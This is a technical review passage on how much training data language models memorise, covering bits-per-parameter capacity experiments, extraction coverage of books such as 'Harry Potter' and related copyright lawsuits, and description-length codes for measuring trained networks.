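Two other studies from 2026 found capacities below 1 bit per parameter. In one of them, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers to attach a random label to each random sequence of four tokens. They counted only the labels towards storage, and each label carried 6.85 bits because there were 115 possible labels. For each network, they took the most bits it stored at any of eight dataset sizes. Across networks, this maximum rose by 0.785 bits for each added parameter, with a 95% interval from 0.766 to 0.825.

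Their training settings probably explain much of the low figure. Song and Ye wanted to compare memorisation with learning arithmetic under the same conditions, and those conditions discourage memorisation. They used strong weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, and dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training. They also stopped a run after 100 passes without a clear improvement in the loss. The networks were very narrow, with widths from 10 to 22. Song and Ye describe the result as the storage achieved under these conditions, not as an upper limit for the design.

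Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained networks on 100,000 random 100-bit strings. A string's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common string appeared a tenth as often as the most common. They counted a string as memorised, and all 100 of its bits as stored, once the network predicted at least 90% of the bits correctly. The capacity was about 0.5 bits per parameter for one-layer networks and 1 for twelve-layer networks.

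These figures are low partly because some strings appeared far more often than others. In the longer runs, the network saw about 51 million strings, counting repeats. The most frequent string appeared about 4 million times, the 10,000th most frequent about 420 times and the least frequent about 42 times. The network therefore saw many strings far fewer than 1,000 times, and the loss was still falling slowly when training ended.

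The number of exposures a string needs also varies. Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings partway through training, and the networks memorised the new ones faster than the first set. After the switch, a one-layer network with 57 million parameters learned some strings from a single presentation. It had learned a general way to pick out and store strings, although it forgot the old ones as it learned the new. The figure of 1,000 exposures therefore applies to networks that start from scratch on one kind of data, and a large network late in its training may need far fewer.

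### Why the figures differ

The table compares the main results.

| Data | Training | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings of 64 tokens | A million steps, bfloat16 | Bits saved on all tokens | 3.51 |
| Random strings of 64 tokens | A million steps, float32 | Bits saved on all tokens | 3.83 |
| Biographies | 1,000 exposures | Bits saved on names and attributes | 2 |
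| Biographies | 100 exposures | Bits saved on names and attributes | 1 |
| Random facts (at least 1,560) | Up to 40,000 exposures, extensive tuning | All bits of every fact, with perfect recall required | 2.04–2.19 |
| Random labels | Up to 5,000 passes, settings that discourage memorisation | Bits saved on labels | 0.785 |
| Random strings of 100 bits | Unequal numbers of exposures | 100 bits per string with at least 90% accuracy | 0.5–1 |

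Training time explains some of the spread, since going from 100 to 1,000 exposures doubled the result for biographies. But it can't explain all of it, because Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures and still found only about 2.2 bits per parameter with the GPT-2 design, well below the 3.51 for random strings.

The task probably matters too. A network that has to recall every fact perfectly gets no credit for partial knowledge, whereas the measure for random strings counts every saved bit, even if the network can't reproduce any string in full. The biographies also require the network to learn the language the facts are written in. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

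Tuning can change both the measured capacity and how it appears to grow with network size. Basareh and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the number of examples per update, and found that the minimum width rose roughly as *N*⁰·⁷⁵ instead of logarithmically. Training on random batches also caused sudden jumps in the loss. Using the entire dataset for every update removed the jumps and allowed narrower networks to succeed.

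Lastly, estimates differ because parameters are counted differently. In the largest random-fact experiment, the same network stores 152 bits per parameter if the count excludes the embedding table and 2.2 if it includes it. Allen-Zhu and Li exclude the table's rows for tokens that never occur in their biographies, so they count only 88 million of the 124 million parameters in the smallest standard version of GPT-2. If that network stores 2 bits per counted parameter, it stores about 1.4 bits per parameter overall. A published figure therefore applies to another model only if that model's parameters are counted in the same way.

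### Lower bounds

Each of these experiments measures how much a particular training procedure stored. As Morris and colleagues point out, training improves the weights in small steps and can settle on a solution far from the best one. Longer training, better settings or a different kind of data might therefore give a higher figure. The only certain upper limit is the space the weights occupy, which is 16 bits per parameter in bfloat16.

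The figure from Nguyen and colleagues is a looser estimate because of the 90% threshold. If a network gets 10% of the bits in a 100-bit string wrong, without indicating which ones, recovering the exact string takes another 47 bits. The network has then saved only 53 bits, but the estimate counts all 100. The threshold can also lower the estimate, because it excludes any partial information the network holds about strings below it. Nguyen and colleagues note that the figure may depend on the threshold, the string length and the training settings.

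Someone who wants to measure a particular network's capacity should therefore train the same design with the same settings on random data, and report how many times it saw each example and which parameters were counted. The result is a limit on what the network can store when trained that way, but doesn't show how much the original network has stored about its real training data, which may be much less.

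### Theorems that need fewer parameters

Mathematicians have studied the same question without training any networks, by looking for the smallest network that can give the right label to each of *N* inputs under some choice of weights. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that about √*N* parameters, ignoring factors that grow with the logarithm of *N*, are enough for a transformer when each input sequence has one label. They also prove that no transformer with substantially fewer can handle every possible labelling. The theorem assumes that the vectors representing different tokens are at least a minimum distance apart. Without such an assumption, a 1997 result they cite shows that at least (*N* − 1)/2 parameters are needed.

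This seems to conflict with the experiments, in which the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data. Basareh and colleagues suggest that insufficient training and tuning account for the difference. But no amount of training could achieve √*N* with ordinary weights. A million random yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so a network with only 1,000 parameters would have to store an average of 1,000 bits in each, and this average would grow as √*N*. With 16-bit weights, a million labels need at least 62,500 parameters, and doubling the labels doubles this minimum.

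The theorem therefore relies on weights whose precision grows with the dataset. Kajitsuka and Sato account for this by also counting the bits needed to store each parameter. Multiplying that number by the number of parameters gives the network's total size in bits, which can't be less than the information in random labels. Their construction uses about √*N* layers, so it gets deeper as the dataset grows, unlike the single-layer networks in the width experiment.

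Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, prove that when transformers have a fixed number of digits per parameter, the number of parameters they need for the hardest datasets grows in proportion to *N*, apart from smaller factors. This remains true if the network can write out intermediate steps before it answers. The result is consistent with the linear growth in the experiments, but it does not determine the number of bits per parameter because it holds only up to a constant factor.

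## Estimating how much of a book or a corpus a model can reproduce

A model's capacity in bits per parameter limits how much of its training data it could reproduce. At 3.6 bits per parameter, roughly the figure for random strings, a model with 70 billion parameters could store 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. Spread evenly over a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that is 0.017 bits per token. Ordinary prose takes about 3 bits per token to encode, so the weights could store, on average, only about 0.6% of the bits needed to reproduce a passage.

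At an assumed 3 bits per token, a book of 100,000 tokens takes 300,000 bits to encode, about one part in 840,000 of the model's capacity. The model could therefore store many thousands of books in full, even though it has room for less than 0.6% of the corpus.

This calculation extrapolates a long way from small networks. The largest network in the main random-string comparison had about 7 million parameters, a ten-thousandth of the size assumed here. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hubble* that controlled studies of this kind use small models that differ substantially from commercial ones. A real model is also trained on most of its text far fewer times than those networks were trained on their random strings, and its weights must also store general knowledge. But the conclusion holds even if the 's capacity is much lower, because at a tenth of a bit per parameter the model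 would still have room for more than 23,000 such books.

Someone who asks how much a model can reproduce of its training data may mean the average share across the corpus or the share of one particular work. The two can differ greatly, and each must be measured on a different sample.

### The average over a corpus

A tester can estimate a model's average extraction rate by drawing random passages from the corpus, running an extraction test on each, and reporting the share that pass. Cooper and colleagues did this for nine models trained on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate was about 0.6%.

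If 60 of 10,000 random passages pass, the estimate is 0.6%, with a 95% margin of sampling error of about 0.15 percentage points either way. The passages have to come from all parts of the books. Using only the first 100 tokens of each file would mostly test title pages and copyright notices, which are nearly the same in many books and which models reproduce especially well.

Even a precise average doesn't show how much of any one book the model can reproduce. The rate would be 0.6% whether the model could reproduce 1,200 of the 200,000 books in full and nothing from the others, or 0.6% of every book. A sample of 10,000 passages includes none from about 95% of the books. Cooper and colleagues note that defendants in copyright cases rely on such low averages when they call memorisation a rare bug, whereas courts generally judge infringement work by work.

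### One book, tested with overlapping windows

To test a single book, Cooper and colleagues start at the beginning, take enough text for 100 tokens, and calculate the extraction probability *q* of the last 50 tokens given the first 50. They then move ten characters forward and repeat until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which gives about 27,000 windows.

The windows overlap heavily because testing many starting points finds more of the memorised text. The result can depend on exactly where a window starts, and outsiders rarely know how the developer cut the book into sequences for training. A window also fails if it contains a single word that the model would never produce, although a window slightly further on may pass.

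The result is the extraction coverage of the book at a threshold *τ*:

coverage(*τ*) = characters inside at least one suffix with *q* ≥ *τ* / all characters in the book.

Each character counts once, even if several successful suffixes contain it. If one successful suffix covers characters 1,001 to 1,200 and another covers 1,101 to 1,300, together they cover 300 characters, not 400.

Coverage can be much higher than an extraction rate from random passages, so the two aren't directly comparable. A 50-token suffix has roughly 200 characters, so with a step of ten characters, most characters lie in about 20 different suffixes, and a character counts as covered if extraction succeeds for any one of them. If extraction succeeds for 1% of the windows, coverage is about 20% when their suffixes don't overlap, but only slightly above 1% when the windows are all consecutive. Part of the difference between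 a coverage of 20% for one book and an average extraction rate of 0.6% for a corpus therefore comes from the method of measurement.

Coverage also depends on how much of the book the tester supplies as a prefix. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. But some long stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* couldn't be extracted at any prefix length tested. For most of the books tested this way, the gains were levelling off by 800 tokens.

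This method could overestimate memorisation, since it gives the model thousands of chances per book. Cooper and colleagues therefore ran it on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no suffix had a probability near the usual threshold of 0.001. In one of these novels, the highest probability among about 62,000 windows was around 10⁻¹⁶. They also tested the Coates book on Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 reproduced text in only four small areas, including a passage from the King James Bible and a quotation from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Both were probably in its training data from other sources.

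### How the threshold changes the answer

The table shows coverage of two novels at three thresholds. *Harry Potter* refers to the first book in the series, and *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | *q* ≥ 0.01 | *q* ≥ 0.1 | *q* ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
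| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

At the study's standard threshold of 0.001, Llama 3.1 70B covers about 96.3% of *Harry Potter*. Depending on the threshold, someone could use the same measurement to report that the model has memorised nearly all of the book or less than half of it.

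If a suffix's probability is above the 0.5 threshold, greedy decoding reproduces it every time. That probability is the product of 50 token probabilities, so each of them must also be above 0.5, which makes every token the model's top choice. At a probability of 0.001, a user who samples at random would need about 1,000 attempts on average to produce the suffix once. Lower thresholds are suited to showing that the weights hold the text, and higher ones to judging whether a user is likely to see it.

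The choice of threshold affects some comparisons more than others. Llama 3.1 70B covers far more of *Harry Potter* than Llama 1 65B does at every threshold, though the ratio between them grows from under 4 at 0.01 to almost 10 at 0.5. For *Sandman Slim*, the order of the models changes, with Llama 3.1 70B slightly ahead of Pythia 12B at 0.01 but behind it at 0.1 and 0.5. Differences of a tenth of a percentage point may come from a copyright notice or other standard text, so they are weak grounds for ranking models.

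Even the length of the book depends on what the tester counts as part of it. The Books3 file of *Harry Potter* ends with the first chapter of the next book in the series, and the file of George Orwell's *1984* contains an editor's foreword that Llama 3.1 70B has not memorised. Testers should say which edition they used and whether they removed such additions.

### Two hundred books and fourteen models

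Cooper and colleagues applied this method to 200 books from Books3 and 14 models with downloadable weights, in more than 3,000 experiments. They drew 100 of the books at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including works by the authors suing Meta, popular books that they expected models to have memorised, and some obscure ones. The full set of 200 therefore can't be used to estimate the average over Books3.

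Most of the models had memorised hardly anything from most of the books, as far as this test could detect. For David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* and Graham Greene's *The Third Man*, no model reproduced much beyond the copyright notice. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coverage for more books than any other model. Its coverage was still below 2% for most books, but above 10% for many.

Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B had memorised several books almost entirely, including *1984*, *The Great Gatsby*, *The Hobbit*, *Ulysses* and *Harry Potter*. Coverage could also be high for books that the researchers had not picked for their popularity. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49.1% of *The Alchemist* by Paulo Coelho, which was in the random half of the sample.

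Coverage differed just as much between models of similar size. For *The Alchemist*, it was about 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, two Chinese models whose developers have not disclosed whether they used Books3. Coverage also differed between books by the same author, as Cooper and colleagues found for Coates. A model's coverage of one book is therefore a poor guide to its coverage of another.

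Every window supplies 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage does not by itself show that a model can write out a book from start to finish. If a book consisted of 2,000 consecutive suffixes that each had a probability of 0.5, the chance of getting all of them right in one random sample would be 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate the whole of *Harry Potter* with beam search instead of random sampling. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words, then only chapter headings as it continued from its own output. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. It scored 0.992 on a measure of word-by-word similarity where 1 means identical, and most of the differences were in formatting. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case, unrepresentative of most of the books they tested.

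### Copies, corpus size and model size

How often a book's text occurs in the training data is more likely than lack of space to explain why models reproduce some books and not others. At 300,000 bits per book, all of Books3 would take about 60 billion bits, roughly a quarter of the capacity assumed for a model with 70 billion parameters. Trillions of other tokens also take up that capacity, but this applies equally to *Sandman Slim* and *Harry Potter*, so lack of space does not explain the difference.

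Text from a popular book enters a web corpus through pirated copies, reviews, quotation sites and fan pages. All seven of the largest models in the study had memorised the same two regions of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations that are all over the internet. Coverage that comes only from such passages doesn't show that a model was trained on the rest of the book, but reproducing long stretches of little-quoted text is good evidence that it was.

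OpenAI (2026), in its defence against a lawsuit by book authors, also names duplication as one of the main causes of memorisation. The company says that nothing in the initial training lets a model distinguish a common idiom from a copyrighted passage that many people quote. OpenAI had begun removing duplicates from its training data by 2019, first exact copies and later near-copies and often-repeated phrases.

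Observing finished models can't show how much of the effect comes from repetition, because popular text may differ from obscure text in other ways, such as being simpler. Wei and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment on models much larger than those in the capacity studies. They trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, and added book passages, invented biographies and test questions to the training data of one model in each pair. They randomly chose how many times each added item would appear, from 0 to 256. To keep these counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the added material.

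The models memorised an item better when it made up a larger share of the corpus. They memorised a password that appeared once in 100 billion tokens more strongly than one that appeared once in 500 billion. Predicting memorisation therefore requires knowing the size of the corpus as well as the number of copies.

Memorisation also depends on when a text appears in training. Wei and colleagues trained six further models in which the inserted texts appeared only during certain phases, and found that models could forget text that appeared only early in training. This may also help to explain the effect of corpus size, since in a longer training run more material follows a text's last occurrence. They recommend placing sensitive data early in training and diluting it with more text. Neither measure would do much to prevent memorisation of a bestseller, because quotations from it recur throughout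 the corpus.

The experiment still falls well short of commercial scale. As Wei and colleagues acknowledge, its largest corpus is a thirtieth of the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. The experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for how many copies a much larger model needs.

Model size is the other well-known influence on how much a model reproduces. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that larger models reproduce more of their training data, and that models reproduce more when given longer prefixes. The study of 200 books generally found the same, with Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, reproducing much less than Llama 3.1 70B.

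But size cannot account for the difference between Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B. The newer model has only 8% more parameters, yet at a threshold of 0.01 it covers three and a half times as much of *Harry Potter*. Its training corpus was also much larger, so the book should have made up a smaller share of it. Either the newer model was trained on the text more often or its training made it retain the text better, and we can't tell which from extraction tests. Cooper and colleagues found that, at a given size, newer Llama models usually memorised more of a book than older ones.

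### Deployed systems and ordinary use

The tests on books used base models, but companies that run chat services add safeguards. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and checks their output with a filter built from passages that were easy to extract in tests. Even so, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that researchers have extracted near-verbatim text of copyrighted books from some deployed systems.

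Ordinary users seldom see such text. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI said in a brief of 23 October 2026, in its dispute with The New York Times and other news publishers, that its expert had found 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' articles in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. That is 0.00012%, or about one conversation in 830,000. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in September, gives the same count and adds that the publishers' own experts arrived at rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%.

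OpenAI reports that the 20 million conversations contain 14 verbatim or nearly verbatim copies of passages from the 212 books in the authors' lawsuit. Twelve were at most 32 words long, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. Most would be too short to count in the standard extraction test.

These rates indicate how often users receive copied text. At one in 830,000, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copies. The rates don't measure coverage, however. Most conversations have nothing to do with the works in the lawsuits, so one would expect a low rate even if the weights held every one of these works in full. The safeguards lower the rate further without necessarily removing anything from the weights.

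The rate is far higher when someone tries to obtain the text. An expert for the authors sent OpenAI's models more than 5.3 million prompts, most of them passages from the books with an instruction to continue. By OpenAI's account, 0.53% of the attempts produced text from the books, about 7,500 times the rate in ordinary conversations. The company stresses that the longest continuous excerpt, 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, was only 0.62% of that book. But a model could reproduce a large part of a book in short pieces, so the length of the longest excerpt doesn't show how much of the book the model can reproduce.

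In the news cases, the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and some non-public models. OpenAI reports that the experts obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of the text of those articles. These figures are closer to an estimate of how much the models can reproduce, though OpenAI benefits from a low number. They also concern older systems, since the lawsuits cover models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini.

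The publishers also dispute the sample of conversations. In a motion of July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations and replacing millions of those they had requested. They say this skewed the sample, and they want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it. The motion was still pending in September, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. If the missing conversations contained more copying than the rest, the true rate is higher than 0.00012%. But only a very large bias would make copying common. Even if the sample missed nine copies out of ten, only about one conversation in 83,000 would contain one.

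### Do the weights contain a copy?

Another question in the lawsuits is whether the model itself is a copy of the works it has memorised. If it is, making the model and each download of its weights could infringe copyright, even if nobody ever obtains the text from it. Fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, might still protect the developer.

In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue that memorised text is in the model in the legal sense too. If a model can output a memorised passage, they argue, its parameters must encode that passage, because "there is nowhere else it could be". As a claim about information, this is hard to dispute once a tester has ruled out text that the model copied from the prompt or that any competent model could predict. OpenAI states in its filing against the authors that a model does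 not store any particular excerpt during training, but in the same filing it describes how a model can encode an often-repeated passage and later generate it word for word. The two statements are compatible only if "store" means keeping the passage as a separate, readable file.

It is less clear whether such an encoding is legally a copy. The US Copyright Office holds that weights are fixed in a tangible medium and that anything they contain is therefore a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper point out that the Office cites no court decision for this. They think that, under current law, courts will most likely look at what the model does and find a copy of a work in it only if extracting that work is straightforward. They consider this outcome unsatisfactory as policy. Lemley, a law professor, has represented AI companies in some of these cases, including Meta and Anthropic.

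Under such a test, Llama 3.1 70B might well contain a copy of *Harry Potter* and almost certainly would not contain one of *Sandman Slim*. For the many books in between, the answer would depend on choices like those made when measuring coverage. The law has no equivalent of *τ*, and the effort needed to extract a passage varies with the method. A partly memorised passage that the model almost never outputs would presumably not count.

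Models memorise some books more than others, which also makes it difficult for authors to sue as a group. In a class action, the members' claims must rest on the same central facts. Cooper and colleagues argue that claims about memorisation rarely do, since a model may have memorised one member's novel and nothing from another's.

Potential legal liability is greatest for models that anyone can download. Cooper and colleagues assume that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times, which they consider a conservative figure. Each download could be an infringing distribution of *Harry Potter*. Damages under US law can reach $150,000 per work, and a court can order the destruction of infringing copies. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers distributes no such copies. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly because of this difference.

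Courts have so far disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court held that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics it had output. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the High Court in London decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. The cases involved different kinds of models and works, so each court could be right about the model it considered.

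American judges have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data, but Lemley and Cooper note that they have not yet ruled on whether a model contains copies of what it has memorised. In 2025, two federal courts in California ruled on a separate question, holding that training language models on books was fair use. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Judge Sidney Stein had not ruled on fair use in the OpenAI cases as of mid-November 2026.

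## Measuring the description length of the trained network itself

Extraction and coverage tests apply to particular texts, but the MDL sum requires L(*H*), the number of bits it takes to describe the whole trained network. The size of the weights file is only an upper limit on what the network could have learned, because the file is the same size before and after training. Before training, the weights are random numbers that a short program can regenerate from a seed, so a 14-gigabyte file may have a description of a few kilobytes.

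Ordinary compression programs barely lower this limit. Delétang and colleagues compressed the weights of a network with 38 million parameters to 92.2% of their original size with gzip, and to 89.1% with LZMA2, a stronger compressor.

Leaving out the weights understates the description length, especially for large networks. In the Wikipedia test, the best result before counting weights came from Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, which reduced the gigabyte of text to 8.3% of its size. Adding the network at two bytes per parameter brings the total to 14,008.3%. For a network with 3.2 million parameters, the same addition raises the total from 17.0% to only 17.7%. Chinchilla saves a further 8.7% of the original text size but takes up about 140 gigabytes more, so at these rates its total would become the smaller of the two after about 1.6 terabytes of similar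 text.

Leaving out the size of the weights matters even more when compressing training data, since the weights may already contain that data. A fair total has to include the weights, encoded more compactly than in the raw file.

### Two-part codes with rounded weights

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared several such codes on image classification. The sender and receiver both have the images, but only the sender has the labels. Without a model, each label in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the labels for its 60,000 training images take 199 kilobits (thousands of bits). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, whose labels take 166 kilobits. A network compresses the labels only if the total number of bits sent, including those needed to describe the network, is below these figures.

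In a two-part code, the sender trains the network and rounds every weight to the nearest point on a grid of, say, 16 evenly spaced values, so each weight takes 4 bits to send. The sender transmits the rounded weights and then the labels, encoded with the rounded network's probabilities. A coarser grid shortens the description of the weights but usually makes the predictions worse, which lengthens the encoded labels. The sender can try several grids and keep the one that gives the shortest total message.

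At 4 bits each, a million weights take up 4,000 kilobits, about 20 times as many as it takes to send the MNIST labels without a network. Even at one bit each, the weights would take up about five times as many as the labels. Methods for shrinking networks to fit on mobile phones also remove unneeded weights, but the published results that Blier and Ollivier collected still came to more than 400 kilobits for MNIST and 14,000 for CIFAR-10.

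Restricting training to a few random directions in the space of all weights gives a shorter description. The sender and receiver generate the directions from a shared seed, so the sender transmits only how far to move along each one. On MNIST, 290 directions were enough for 90% accuracy, and at 32 bits each they take 9.28 kilobits. This excludes the labels, which would take roughly another 47 kilobits to encode using a network that is right 90% of the time and equally confident about every image.

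The total also depends on the code for the weights. A fixed grid treats all values as equally likely, but any probability distribution over the weights (a prior) gives a valid code. Shaw and colleagues prove that, with some priors for transformers, the shortest total comes within a constant of the shortest that any two-part code can achieve as the network's time and memory limits grow. They also built a version of such a code that training software can optimise directly. It gave a short description to a network that they had constructed by hand for an algorithmic task. Standard training from random weights failed to find one with such a short description, so a good code alone does not guarantee a short total.

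### The variational code

A fixed grid uses as many bits for a weight that hardly affects the predictions as for one that has to be exact. In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed a method that avoids this. Researchers now call it the variational code.

The sender and receiver first agree on a prior *α* over the weights. Blier and Ollivier used a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each weight. Instead of training a single value for each weight, the sender trains a mean and a standard deviation. Together these define a second distribution, *β*, whose spread shows how precisely each weight needs to be specified. The code length is

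KL(*β* ‖ *α*) + average code length of the labels under weights drawn from *β*.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂(*β*/*α*) over weights drawn from *β*. If the data do not constrain a weight, *β* can stay equal to *α*, and the divergence is zero. If *β* has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.0125, a quarter of the prior's, the divergence is about 2 bits.

The sender still has to transmit actual weights, which would normally take more than KL bits. To reduce this, the sender draws the weights from *β*, using the bits of another message as the source of randomness. Once the receiver has the weights and the labels, they can repeat the training to find *β* and work out which random bits the sender used. The receiver thus gets part of the other message without any extra transmission, and subtracting those bits from the length of the encoded weights leaves the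 KL term.

Training then minimises the sum of both terms. For CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier compressed the labels to 89.0 kilobits. For MNIST, their paper gives 22.2 kilobits in one place and 24.1 in another. The networks with the shortest codes were small and less accurate than networks trained in the usual way, and they classified at most 66.5% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly. If this were the best possible code, it would mean that the most accurate networks do not compress their data.

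### The prequential code

In a prequential code, the sender divides the labels into blocks and encodes the first block by uniform guessing. Both sides then train the same network on that block, starting from the same random seed. The sender encodes the second block with this network, both sides retrain on the first two blocks, and so on to the end. The receiver always has the labels needed for the next round of training, so the sender never has to transmit a weight. The code length is

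L_preq = Σ −log₂ *p*(label | image, network trained on the earlier blocks).

On MNIST, Blier and Ollivier's best network needed 4.10 kilobits to encode the labels, or 0.07 bits per label, which is five to six times less than the variational code. It classified 99.5% of new images correctly. The table gives the code lengths in kilobits, and the two-part figures are lower bounds because they cover only the weights.

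| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part, shrunken network | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Two-part, random directions | over 9.28 | over 92.8 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

Oddly, the variational code does much worse, even though training minimises its length directly. Blier and Ollivier suggest that independent bell curves may describe the suitable weights poorly, or that the optimisation may stop short of the best solution. They doubt that the prior is the cause, because several other priors gave similar results. A long code may therefore result from the coding method, so it is weak evidence that a network is complicated.

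A weakness of the prequential code is that a large network trained on a few examples may predict the next block worse than uniform guessing would. On CIFAR-10, the best network beat uniform guessing on new labels after about 1,000 images, but needed 5,000 to make up for its early losses. Switching during the encoding to whichever of several models predicts best reduces these early losses.

Computing the code length doesn't require a receiver, only the loss on each block before the network trains on it. With the 40 blocks and the training lengths that Yang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the repeated training still takes roughly six times as much computation as a single training run. A version that needs less computation updates the network continuously and adds up the loss on each batch just before the network trains on it. Ordinary training software already records this loss.

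### Regret and excess description length

L_preq is the length of a description of the labels and the network together. To isolate the network's part, we subtract the number of bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has the trained network. Two recent papers do this in different ways.

Yang and colleagues subtract the final network's total code length on the training labels, L_train. The result is the regret:

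regret = L_preq − L_train.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead subtract what the final network would need, on average, for the same number of new items. If *n* is the number of training items and ℓ_test is the average code length of a new one, then

excess description length = L_preq − *n* × ℓ_test.

They designed this measure to study whether fine-tuning teaches a language model something new or merely brings out an ability it already had.

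Suppose a network trains on 10,000 items and L_preq is 9,000 bits. The final network encodes each training item in 0.1 bits and each new item in 0.4 bits. The regret is 9,000 − (10,000 × 0.1) = 8,000 bits, and the excess description length is 9,000 − (10,000 × 0.4) = 5,000 bits.

When both quantities come from the same training run and the same L_preq, subtracting one from the other gives

regret − excess description length = *n* × ℓ_test − L_train = *n* × (ℓ_test − ℓ_train),

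where ℓ_train is L_train divided by *n*. The bracket is the generalisation gap in bits. In the example, the gap is 0.3 bits, and 10,000 × 0.3 = 3,000 bits is indeed the difference between 8,000 and 5,000. The condition matters in practice because Yang and colleagues retrain on growing blocks, whereas Donoway and colleagues use the losses from the first pass through the data. They also work mainly in natural logarithms, so their figures have to be converted to bits first.

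The regret and the excess description length both depend on how quickly the network learned. If the learning rate is almost zero for the first half of the data, the early labels take many bits to encode and both quantities grow, even if the final network has learned no more from the data. Donoway and colleagues regard this as appropriate, since training procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to describe the final network. The difference between the two quantities avoids this problem because L_preq cancels out.

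Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between regret per item and the generalisation gap in the loss across 540 networks trained on samples of CIFAR-10. Some correlation is to be expected, since the equation makes regret per item the sum of the gap and the excess description length per item. The result is still useful, because they calculated the regret without a separate test set.

An estimate of a network's own description length can also help predict which patterns a network will learn. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats the total description length of a solution as a fixed number of bits for the model, estimated with prequential coding, plus some bits for each training item. Suppose a rule based on the colour of an image takes 1,000 bits to describe and adds 0.5 bits per label, while a rule based on shape takes 10,000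 bits and adds 0.1. The colour rule gives the shorter total up to 22,500 images, and the shape rule does beyond that. In experiments with coloured digits, the networks' reliance on different features changed with the amount of data, as predicted from these totals.

### Labels learned by heart

Random labels are the clearest example of what regret and excess description length measure. Suppose we label each of *n* images at random from *K* classes and train a network until it gets every label right. The images don't help predict the labels, so the labels contain *n* log₂ *K* bits.

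In the simplest case, the network gives all *K* classes equal probability when it first predicts each training label, so L_preq is *n* log₂ *K*. The final network needs almost no bits to encode the training labels and log₂ *K* bits for each new one. The regret is therefore about *n* log₂ *K*, and the excess description length is about zero. For 50,000 images and ten classes, the regret is about 166,000 bits, which is how much the network has memorised. The excess description length excludes these bits because they don't help the network predict labels for new images.

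In practice, a network that has memorised random labels tends to make confident predictions about new images too, and most of them are wrong. Its accuracy stays at one in ten, but its code length for a new label might rise from 3.32 to 5 bits. If L_preq comes from the first pass through the data, before the network has memorised anything, it is still about 166,000 bits. The excess description length is then 166,000 − 250,000 = −84,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues state that its expected value for random labels is zero, but they assume that memorisation leaves the loss on new items unchanged. Elsewhere in the paper they acknowledge that the excess can be negative when a network memorises at the expense of generalisation.

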